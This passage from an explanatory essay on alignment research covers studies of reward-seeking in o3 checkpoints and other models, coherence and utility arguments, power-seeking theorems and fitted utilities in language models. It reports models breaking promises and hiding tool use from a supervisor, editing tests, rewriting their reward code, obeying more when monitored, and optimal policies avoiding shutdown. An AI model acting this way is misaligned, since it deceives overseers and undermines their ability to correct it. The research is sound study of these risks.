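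A model that already uses a style 98 percent of the time can increase that use by only 2 percentage points, so Højmark and colleagues convert each share p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before averaging over several styles. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts about as much as a rise from 88 to 95 percent.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, because the original model already did so and training had only partly reversed this.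 A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than the gap itself.

### How reward-seeking grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, copies of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities but not safety. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. The four parties were the grader, users, leadership and the fictional EU law. The copies then wrote code in 14 kinds of task.

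On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the training hadn't simply made o3 more responsive to anything it read about.

The grader's advantage over users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but it probably shrank on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues put the chance that it grew on that task at 17 percent.

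The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, which could explain part of the trend. The average gap still grew among responses that recalled the claims correctly, but very few of the early checkpoint's responses did so.

### The broken promise

Quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one test, the model needs a certain tool to finish a programming task, but to get access rights it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps the two. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

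| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both sets of documents, one party wants honesty. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when that party was the grader, but usually broke it when that party was the leadership of the company that built the model. In one transcript, the model reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stayed honest. It then made the promise and used the tool without telling the supervisor.

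The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second task, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

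### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave both models the same documents about programming style. When choosing between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

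Training that rewarded gpt-oss-120b for editing tests made it much more sensitive to a rule about what a grader likes, even though the documents didn't mention editing tests. Kimi K2.5 also learned to edit tests, but its behavior depended far less on what the grader likes. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little effect on another company's model. Task gaming and reward-seeking can therefore grow together, but a high level of one doesn't guarantee a high level of the other.

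### How far these results reach

The o3 findings come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so we can't infer from the 87 percent figure how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise. However, the original gpt-oss-120b is a finished public model, and it already sided with the grader.

Later work suggests that teaching a model good rules first may not prevent the problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b to follow a list of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when they kept rewarding it for following the rules. Some of the earlier training survived, since on simple text tasks it cheated less than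 a model given the same reinforcement learning without the rules. Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating, not reward-seeking, so we don't know whether the rules changed how much the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found activity inside Claude Fable 5's network that represents the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. The suppression mostly affected habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior, according to passages of its report that readers quoted in the discussion of the online summary of Højmark and colleagues' study, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*.

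Models can also recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues tried a simpler version of their experiment that states the grader's preference in the prompt. It detected reward-seeking in both o3 checkpoints, but not the increase they had found using the documents. When the user's message stated the preferences, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 points against one rival and 40 against another. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a trap.

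The documents avoid this problem because nothing in the prompt reveals the test. Among about 80,000 responses, the researchers found only one that expressed doubt about whether the planted information was true. They could detect only written doubts, though, and they are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models. They also needed many attempts to write documents that worked, so if a new model showed no gap, the documents might be at fault.

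The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching, but they may behave very differently once it can no longer affect them. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model certain traits, such as valuing its continued operation as a means to help people. They found that reinforcement learning then widened the difference between how obedient the model was when monitored and when unmonitored. A control model without those traits mostly showed no such difference. So how a model behaves under monitoring can depend on goals it had before reinforcement learning began.

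### Why rare tampering doesn't contradict this

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from flattery up to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never had in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 percent), and in 7 of those it also altered a test that could have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner, who gives a lower count of 8 in 33,000, thinks the rarity of tampering supports his prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward.

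The rate of 0.14 percent is compatible with a model breaking 87 percent of its promises to please a grader, because the two studies measured different things. Denison and colleagues counted how often a model changes the mechanism that scores it, while Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly a model's behavior follows its beliefs about what scores well. A model can be very sensitive to what scores well and still rarely tamper with its scoring, just as a student who studies only what will be on the exam may never think of breaking into the office to change a grade.

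The late o3 checkpoint satisfied the grader by finishing the task, without tampering with the grader. Such a model might never tamper, because it doesn't think of doing so, can't, or expects the grader to penalize it. Conversely, the Qwen model from the previous section overwrote its scoring function in nearly every case, but this may have been a fixed habit that would persist whatever the model believed. The two experiments also used different models with different training, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

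For the same reason, rare tampering is weaker support for Turner's prediction than he suggests. It shows that this Claude model seldom took one particular route to reward, but not what the model would do if it had an easier one.

### Has anyone found a reward optimizer?

We can now compare these results with Turner's 2025 conditions for a reward optimizer, a system that reliably puts reward ahead of the task.

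| Condition | Closest evidence | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling the system to maximize reward | Reward-seeking grew during o3's capabilities training | Yes for reward-seeking, which is a weaker property |
| In a clear choice, the system takes reward without completing the task more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks | The late o3 checkpoint broke 87 percent of its promises | No, because it broke them to complete the task |
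| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself | The Qwen model overwrote its scoring function, and Redwood's models edited their tests | Only in coding environments with a known loophole |

No published system has met all three conditions. The 87 percent exceeds Turner's threshold, but in that task finishing the work also pleased the grader, and the two conflicted only with honesty. The experiments on programming style don't meet the same condition, because the model can complete the task in either style.

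A simpler example comes closer to the choice Turner describes. A user asked the late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, giving up the task for the sake of the reward. But the researchers picked this transcript by hand, and the model did not try to change the grader.

Turner also predicted that even if someone finds a reward optimizer, its behavior will come partly from what the model has read about AI systems that chase reward. Researchers could refute this by reproducing the result in a model that had never seen any text about AI.

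### Why reward-seeking might grow

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader wants is useful in almost every training environment. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a general version of this argument. A pattern of reasoning gains influence over a model if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of system could earn the most reward:

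- *Reward-seekers* want reward, or something closely tied to it.
- *Schemers* want something that they can get only after deployment, so they collect reward in order to reach deployment with their goals intact.
- *Kludges* combine many narrow motives, for example one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model.

A model whose goal is just to do what the user asked earns less reward than these models if some of the tests are wrong. Training could still produce such a model, because it rarely finds the behavior with the highest reward.

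Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish between the numbers a model might pursue. Suppose it pursues a high number in the log file where developers record rewards. If it edits the log, training doesn't reinforce the edit, because the update uses the original number. But if passing more tests is its best way to raise the logged number, training reinforces that behavior. Whether training reinforces a motive can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

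Varied training favors general motives over kludges of narrow ones. A model facing a new kind of task has no narrow motive that fits. If it can work out what the grader will reward, reasoning about the grader helps immediately, and training strengthens that reasoning. This advantage shrinks if developers use only a few reward functions, because a kludge with one motive for each would do just as well.

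The selection argument doesn't settle which of the three kinds we should expect. Mallen and Shlegeris say this also depends on what networks learn most easily. Reward-seeking might be quicker to compute than scheming, because a schemer must also work out why reward serves its further goal. But far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to reward-seeking. Developers also test models before release, and may reject or retrain one that plainly chases reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

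Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a test that could help show whether a model wants reward as an end or as a means. Developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward for its own sake accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the behavior away. A model that mainly wants influence after deployment has a reason to refuse.

### A toy model of the growth

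*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns the argument about varied training into equations. Let p be the share of a model's attempts in which it reasons about its grader. Let S be the average reward of those attempts and L the average reward of the rest. The equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which p grows in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (S − L)

If S is 0.8 and L is 0.5, the growth rate is about 0.003 when p is 1 percent and 0.075 when p is 50 percent, so reasoning about the grader spreads slowly while it is rare.

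Meanwhile, the model also gets better at doing tasks without thinking about the grader. In the toy model, both S and L improve with practice and can reach the same maximum. If L catches up with S while p is still small, p stops growing because there is no longer a difference between them, and the model earns full reward without having become a reward-seeker.

Training in more environments can change which behavior wins out, because some of what a model learns in one environment carries over to similar ones. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking wins out once there are enough different environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

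The prediction depends heavily on the assumptions that every attempt is one of two types and that a model's improvement at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help in attempts where it does think about the grader. The post proposes experiments on small language models to check this. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run and didn't vary the number of environments.

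The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that the post's central contrast blurs two distinctions. The post contrasts taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it. For Byrnes, whether a system plans ahead is one question, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change is another. His example is a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, which gives four cases:

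| | Treats the grading process as something to change | Treats the grading process as fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans ahead | Waits for an opportunity, then seizes control of its reward signal | Works out a plan to force the user to exercise |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Happens to alter its reward, and training reinforces the habit | Happens to pressure the user into exercising, and training reinforces the habit |

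Byrnes was responding to a comment by the post's author, who said that the toy model doesn't specify whether an AI system thinks of reward as a grader's opinion, a number in memory or a cause of changes to its parameters. In the same comment, the author accepted that a reward-seeker could do exactly what its developers intended.

Byrnes's objection doesn't affect the mathematics, which requires only two types of attempt with different average rewards. But a system that studies its grader's taste while treating the grader as fixed would count as a reward-seeker, and so would one that plans to seize the grader. Therefore, even if varied training does make reward-seeking more common, we can't infer from the toy model whether tampering would become more common too.

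## Does having a utility function make a system dangerous?

Researchers have to test each model for reward-seeking. An older argument claims to predict dangerous behavior in any sufficiently capable AI system, whatever its training. It has three steps:

1. A capable system won't let others exploit it or throw away things it wants.
2. A system that avoids such losses acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
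3. A system that maximizes expected utility pursues goals, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

### A penny for the same slice of pizza

The best-known argument for the first two steps is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In its opening example, a person who is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

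1. She pays a penny to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. Someone offers her onion instead of pineapple for free, and she accepts.
3. Someone offers her mushroom instead of onion for free, and she accepts again.

She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Such a series of trades is a *money pump*. Yudkowsky calls her behavior a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy, in this case refusing every trade, does strictly better.

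His second pump works on people who break the independence axiom. In a version of a famous experiment, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires

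u($1 million) > 0.9

and the second requires 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45, so u($1 million) < 0.9.

The second pair of gambles is the same as a coin toss that decides whether the person gets to play the first pair. So Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If she wins the toss, she faces the first pair of gambles and pays another penny to move the switch back.

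Yudkowsky concludes that failing to act like an expected-utility maximizer "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies", and so that we can view any agent that avoids such strategies as an expected-utility maximizer.

He adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a powerful machine would sometimes fall short, but he thinks its remaining mistakes would be too subtle for us to notice. A money pump also costs nothing until somebody operates it. The person with the switch loses two cents only if somebody builds the switch and offers her both trades. The first step is therefore better read as describing a pressure toward coherence than as guaranteeing it.

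Another caveat is that the numbers describe choices and need not match anything the chooser has in mind. Suppose a hospital administrator called Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his choices will fit a consistent price for a life, though he may never have thought of one and may find the idea offensive. The price may not be unique either. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never sees one in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices equally well.

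Yudkowsky's essay is about how an advanced machine would look to us, and names expected utility as "pretty much one obvious candidate". The essay doesn't argue for the third step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that writers on AI risk typically add that step afterward, suggesting that such agents will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

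### The robot that only twitches

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to the move from the second step to the third. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument that all behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system has goals just because its behavior maximizes a utility function.

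A robot whose motor is wired to twitch at every step maximizes expected utility for a suitably chosen utility function. We can define one over whole histories that gives 1 point for each step at which the robot twitches and 0 for any other step. Over 100 steps, the wired robot scores 100, and a robot that did anything else even once would score at most 99. Nobody can exploit the wired robot either, because it responds to every offer by twitching. We used the same method earlier to construct a reward of +1 for whatever action a policy prescribes.

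If the battery runs out after 100 steps, the robot stops moving, but our utility function still fits its behavior because it gives a point for each motionless step that follows. Whatever the robot does, we can write a utility function that gives that behavior the highest possible score.

A robot that plans how to twitch as many times as it can has a reason to plug itself in. If it spends 5 steps doing so, it can run for 1,000 steps and twitch 995 times instead of 100. It therefore also has a reason to guard the socket from anyone who might unplug it. A robot simply wired to twitch does no such planning, and will twitch beside an open socket until its battery dies.

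We could say that either robot "has a utility function", but the phrase would mean something different for each. The wired robot's utility function is a *description* that we wrote to fit its behavior. The planning robot's is part of the *mechanism* that produces its behavior, because its program predicts several futures, counts the twitches in each, and acts on the result. The first two steps of the argument lead at most to a description, but the third step needs a mechanism. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't show that such a mechanism exists, because it only describes the preferences of someone who satisfies its axioms.

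The planning robot is worrying because it would change its behavior if another action led to more twitches. If we blocked its way to the socket, it would look for another route. The mechanism doesn't have to store a list of utilities to do this. We could test for this behavior in a system whose program we can't read, though a finite number of tests wouldn't cover every situation it might face.

### What changes if only outcomes count

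Shah's argument relies on utility functions that score whole histories, including the actions themselves. If we allow such functions, even the pizza trades may not be a mistake, because the person may have enjoyed the swapping. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly somewhere and then pays to fly home. The airline claims to have money-pumped her, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

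Suppose we instead allow only utility functions that score outcomes, such as where the traveler ends up and how much money she has. If she prefers more money to less, the round trip can't maximize any such function, because she ends up at home with less money. The wired robot's description also fails. If we put the robot in a series of rooms where twitching leads to different results, it twitches in all of them. The only ranking that fits this behavior treats all results as equally good, which gives the robot no reason to seize anything.

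Much of the argument holds if it is restricted to systems with preferences about outcomes. A capable system with strong preferences of this kind will choose different means as its circumstances change, and money, computing power and continued operation are useful for achieving many outcomes. But no coherence theorem implies that AI systems will have such preferences, so that premise needs a separate argument.

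Defenders of the coherence argument have recently answered that training makes the premise true. Developers often grade a system by its results, so a system that made circular trades would score badly, and training would remove the tendency. This is reasonable, and some of Shah's supporters accept it, but it is an argument about how developers train systems. Developers can also grade the steps a system takes, and even when they grade results, the argument works only if training produces a policy that pursues those results.

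Even a system that does pursue outcomes may consider only a narrow range of actions, as AlphaZero does when it searches through legal moves. Now imagine a trading program that predicts what trade a ruthless profit-maximizer would make, makes the same trade if it is legal, and otherwise makes none. Its utility function can assign 1 to following this rule and 0 to breaking it. Nobody can exploit inconsistent preferences to drain its money, and it won't make an illegal trade, however profitable. Building it would still be hard, because its developers would need a reliable way to predict the ruthless trader and to recognize illegal trades.

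AI Impacts also replies to Shah that even if coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, it can make some behavior more likely. A system that has some goals and can revise how it works will achieve those goals better if it stops wasting resources. This would push such systems toward acting on their goals more consistently. The argument applies only to systems that already have some goals, so it gives no reason to expect the wired robot to develop any.

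### Are there any coherence theorems?

Shah accepts that we can describe a capable system as a utility maximizer but argues that little follows from this. Thornley disputes the claim that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He reviewed the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences that satisfy four axioms, and exploitation plays no part in it. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives a person's probabilities from her preferences.
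- *Dutch book* arguments do involve exploitation. They prove that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But they restrict only beliefs, not preferences.
- Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, is about dominated policies. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

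Completeness is the weak point. Thornley uses the term *preferential gap* for cases like Ann's choice between music and law, which a small bonus doesn't settle. Suppose Ann owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar. She has a preferential gap between the egg and her long-lost wedding album, whether or not the dollar comes with the egg. If she trades the egg and the dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone, she has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

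But her preferences didn't force her to make either trade. Thornley proposes a rule for people like Ann: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. If Ann follows this rule after giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. The rule also protects her from every money pump that exploits gaps.

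The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Thornley replies that the argument for completeness fails against an agent that follows his rule, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. He also points out that Gustafsson is trying to establish what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on predicting what advanced systems will do.

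In the comments, Shah objected that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose an agent has a price, which may be negative, for switching from any state of the world to any other. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to go from Z back to X, or someone could profit by taking it from X to Y to Z and back again. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. Another critic of *There are no coherence theorems* compared its title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting on the grounds that anyone can reject their assumptions.

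This is partly a dispute over what to call a coherence theorem. Shah and Thornley agree that avoiding exploitation doesn't by itself imply maximizing expected utility, and that completeness is a real assumption. Shah thinks readers should expect an informal summary of a theorem to leave out some of its assumptions. Thornley thinks leaving out completeness misled people, because it is the assumption that most needs defending.

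Shah and Thornley consider different evidence, which is why Shah can describe any agent as a utility maximizer while Thornley says that some agents can't be described that way. Shah starts from what an agent actually does. If Ann follows Thornley's rule, her two choices fit a ranking with the album first, the egg with the dollar second and the egg alone last. Thornley considers Ann's preferences between all options, including ones she never faces. No utility function fits those preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg with the dollar and the egg alone.

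Incomplete preferences alone don't make a system safe. An AI system that can't rank two projects may still prefer either of them to being shut down. But Thornley's result removes an apparent obstacle for designers, who might have thought every capable agent must have complete preferences. He wants to use incomplete preferences to design agents that pursue goals and still let people shut them down.

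### Counting the goals that favor survival

We can ask what most utility functions would favor, rather than whether a system has one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for reward functions that score states. They asked which actions optimal policies take for most of these functions.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, go to the kitchen and stay there, or go to the study and stay there. A reward function gives one of these states a reward of 3 at every step, another 2 and another 1. There are six ways to assign the numbers:

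| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | study |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | study |

In four of the six cases, the optimal policy keeps the robot running. With nine rooms instead of two, it would do so in 90 percent of cases.

The proof depends on swapping rewards. Whenever switching off is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best. So each assignment of rewards that favors switching off has a counterpart that favors staying on. In this example it has two counterparts, because we can also swap with the study.

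The general result covers policies that maximize long-run average reward in an environment with finitely many states. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. If there are at least two states in which the system could remain forever, then for each of them, at least as many arrangements favor ending up elsewhere as favor ending up there. With three or more such states, some reward functions have strictly more arrangements that favor ending up elsewhere. Shutdown is a state that the system can't leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

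Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state. Roughly, it is the average, over many reward functions, of the best value the system can achieve from that state, excluding the reward for the state itself. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the robot can choose between two rooms and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and with three rooms the power is 3/4.

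Actions that lead to more power are usually optimal for most goals, but not always. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the other is optimal for two thirds. Gaining power can delay reaching a goal. For example, the master key to a building lets you enter every room, but if the room you want is already unlocked, it is quicker to go straight there than to collect the key first.

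### What the count leaves out

In this theorem, "most" refers to a share of the possible arrangements, which may differ from their probability because designers don't assign rewards at random. If they choose one of the first two rows of the table, an optimal robot switches itself off every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't favor harmful power-seeking.

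The count also depends on whether goals rank states or sequences of actions. Suppose the robot's program picks one of two buttons on each of two turns, and picking the red button on the first turn cuts power to the motors. The program can still pick a button on the second turn, but it has no effect. Two of the four possible sequences begin with red. If a goal can rank the four sequences in any order, exactly half of the 24 rankings put one of those two at the top, so there is no longer a tendency to avoid shutdown. That tendency depended on restricting goals to those that score the resulting states, a restriction the coherence argument also needed.

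Power in this sense also doesn't require taking anything from people. The robot that keeps a choice of two rooms has more power than one that is switched off, yet it may not bother anyone. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. But they also say agents of the kind they study "would generally stop us from deactivating them" if they could, and conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

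The biggest gap is between optimal and trained policies. An optimal policy maximizes the return by definition, so in the theorem the reward function serves as the system's goal. A trained network may have learned a different goal or none, so the fact that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions doesn't imply that most training runs produce a system that avoids shutdown.

Turner came to think that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. A critic had argued this earlier, pointing out that the optimal arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably let babies know enormous amounts at birth, which doesn't help predict how people behave. Turner disagreed at first, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about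 systems with an internal utility function, where the function is a mechanism.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They call a decision-making procedure *retargetable* if changing its parameters can redirect it to other results. The robot in our table is retargetable, because swapping two rewards redirects it from the off state to a room, but so are many procedures that are far from optimal. If there are more ways to redirect a procedure toward staying on than toward shutting down, most parameter settings lead it to stay on. Turner thinks this paper has a better chance of applying to real training, which developers can aim at many different results. However, the result is still about most settings, and developers choose theirs deliberately.

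Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take account of what training teaches. They call a reward function a *training-compatible goal* if the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal under it. For the agent that learned to run to a coin at the end of each level, compatible goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end. They assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random.

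The trained agent then enters a new situation, where it can choose whether to shut down and can't return to any state it saw in training. Training put no limits on the rewards of these new states, so we can swap them and the resulting goal is still compatible with training. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 5 once, while a certain room gives 2 per visit and the agent can visit it often enough to count as two visits after discounting. Shutting down is worth 5 and the room is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, so the agent avoids shutdown. Now suppose there are n such states that the agent can keep revisiting. Leaving out goals that value both choices equally, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favor avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 percent when n is nine.

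This is progress, because it separates the learned goal from the reward function used in training. But some of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list are strong. The agent must learn a goal, pursue it optimally and give enough weight to the future, and its rewards can't be negative. The least plausible assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training. Most of these goals attach arbitrary numbers to states the agent has never seen, so an agent with a randomly chosen one would probably have gone somewhere arbitrary when researchers moved the coin. The real agent generalized in a regular way, running to the end of the level as it had in training. An agent that had learned to accept shutdown in training might also accept it in new situations. Counting compatible goals can't settle how networks generalize, which is an empirical question.

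In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad considers several power-seeking theorems, including those of Turner and his co-authors and of Krakovna and Kramar. He argues that they don't show that AI systems would tend to be motivated to seek enough power to disempower humanity, which the case for catastrophe requires.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this fact has limited predictive value. In many situations, which option gives an agent more power depends on its goals. Running a bank and running a laboratory, for example, give an agent different abilities, so we can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that power is useful. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when it has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with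 almost any goal. On this view, how well the theory predicts an AI system's behavior depends partly on how much power people make it possible for the system to gain.

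## Do language models have utilities or values?

The theorems about power-seeking describe what a system would do if it had a utility function. Other researchers have tried to find out whether existing language models have one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted utilities to the answers, and concluded that value systems have emerged in large models. They also reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

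### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed the model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only about 9,000, mostly ones that seemed close in utility.

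Models sometimes contradict themselves, so no single ranking fits every answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *random utility model*, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and spread σ. The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8, the denominator is 1 and the model should pick x in Φ(0.8), or 79 percent, of its answers. A program adjusts the means and spreads until such predictions match the recorded answers.

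To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues predicted models' choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. They got 92.0 percent right for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answers at random. Accuracy rose with a model's general ability, as measured by a broad exam called MMLU (correlation 0.76). Circular preferences also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models.

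As with reward models, a large gap between two options on the fitted scale shows that a model reliably picks one over the other, not necessarily that it rates that option much higher. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by also fitting utilities to gambles and comparing them with the gambles' expected utilities, calculated from the utilities of their outcomes. The mismatch shrank as models became more capable, so for capable models the fitted scale is at least closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

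Forced choices can't establish that a model's preferences are complete, because the model has no way to decline. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000. But when offered $3,000 or the car, it chose whichever option was labelled A, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average the two orders, which gives an even split. In support, they show that averaging improves the fit for many models. But the repeated A could also reflect a preferential gap, like Ann's between music and law. Offering $3,100 instead of $3,000 would help to distinguish the two.

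### How a gap in utility becomes an exchange rate

For the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

u(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here b is the utility of saving one life, and a is how steeply utility rises with the number of lives saved. Two quantities are an even trade if their utilities are equal.

In an invented example, country P has the curve 0.5 × ln(N) and country Q has the curve 0.5 × ln(N) + 1.15.

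1. Saving one life in Q has a utility of 1.15.
2. To match it, N lives in P must satisfy 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15.
3. So ln(N) = 2.3, and N is about 10.

The exchange rate is ten lives in P for one in Q. It doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utilities, since doubling every number doubles both sides of the equation, but it depends heavily on the slope a. In the table, only the slope changes. The gap between the countries stays at 1.15, and the combined spread is 1 for every choice.

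| Slope (a) | Picks Q over P when the numbers are equal | Picks ten lives over one in the same country | Lives in P that match one in Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | 99% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 87% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 87% | 72% | 100 |

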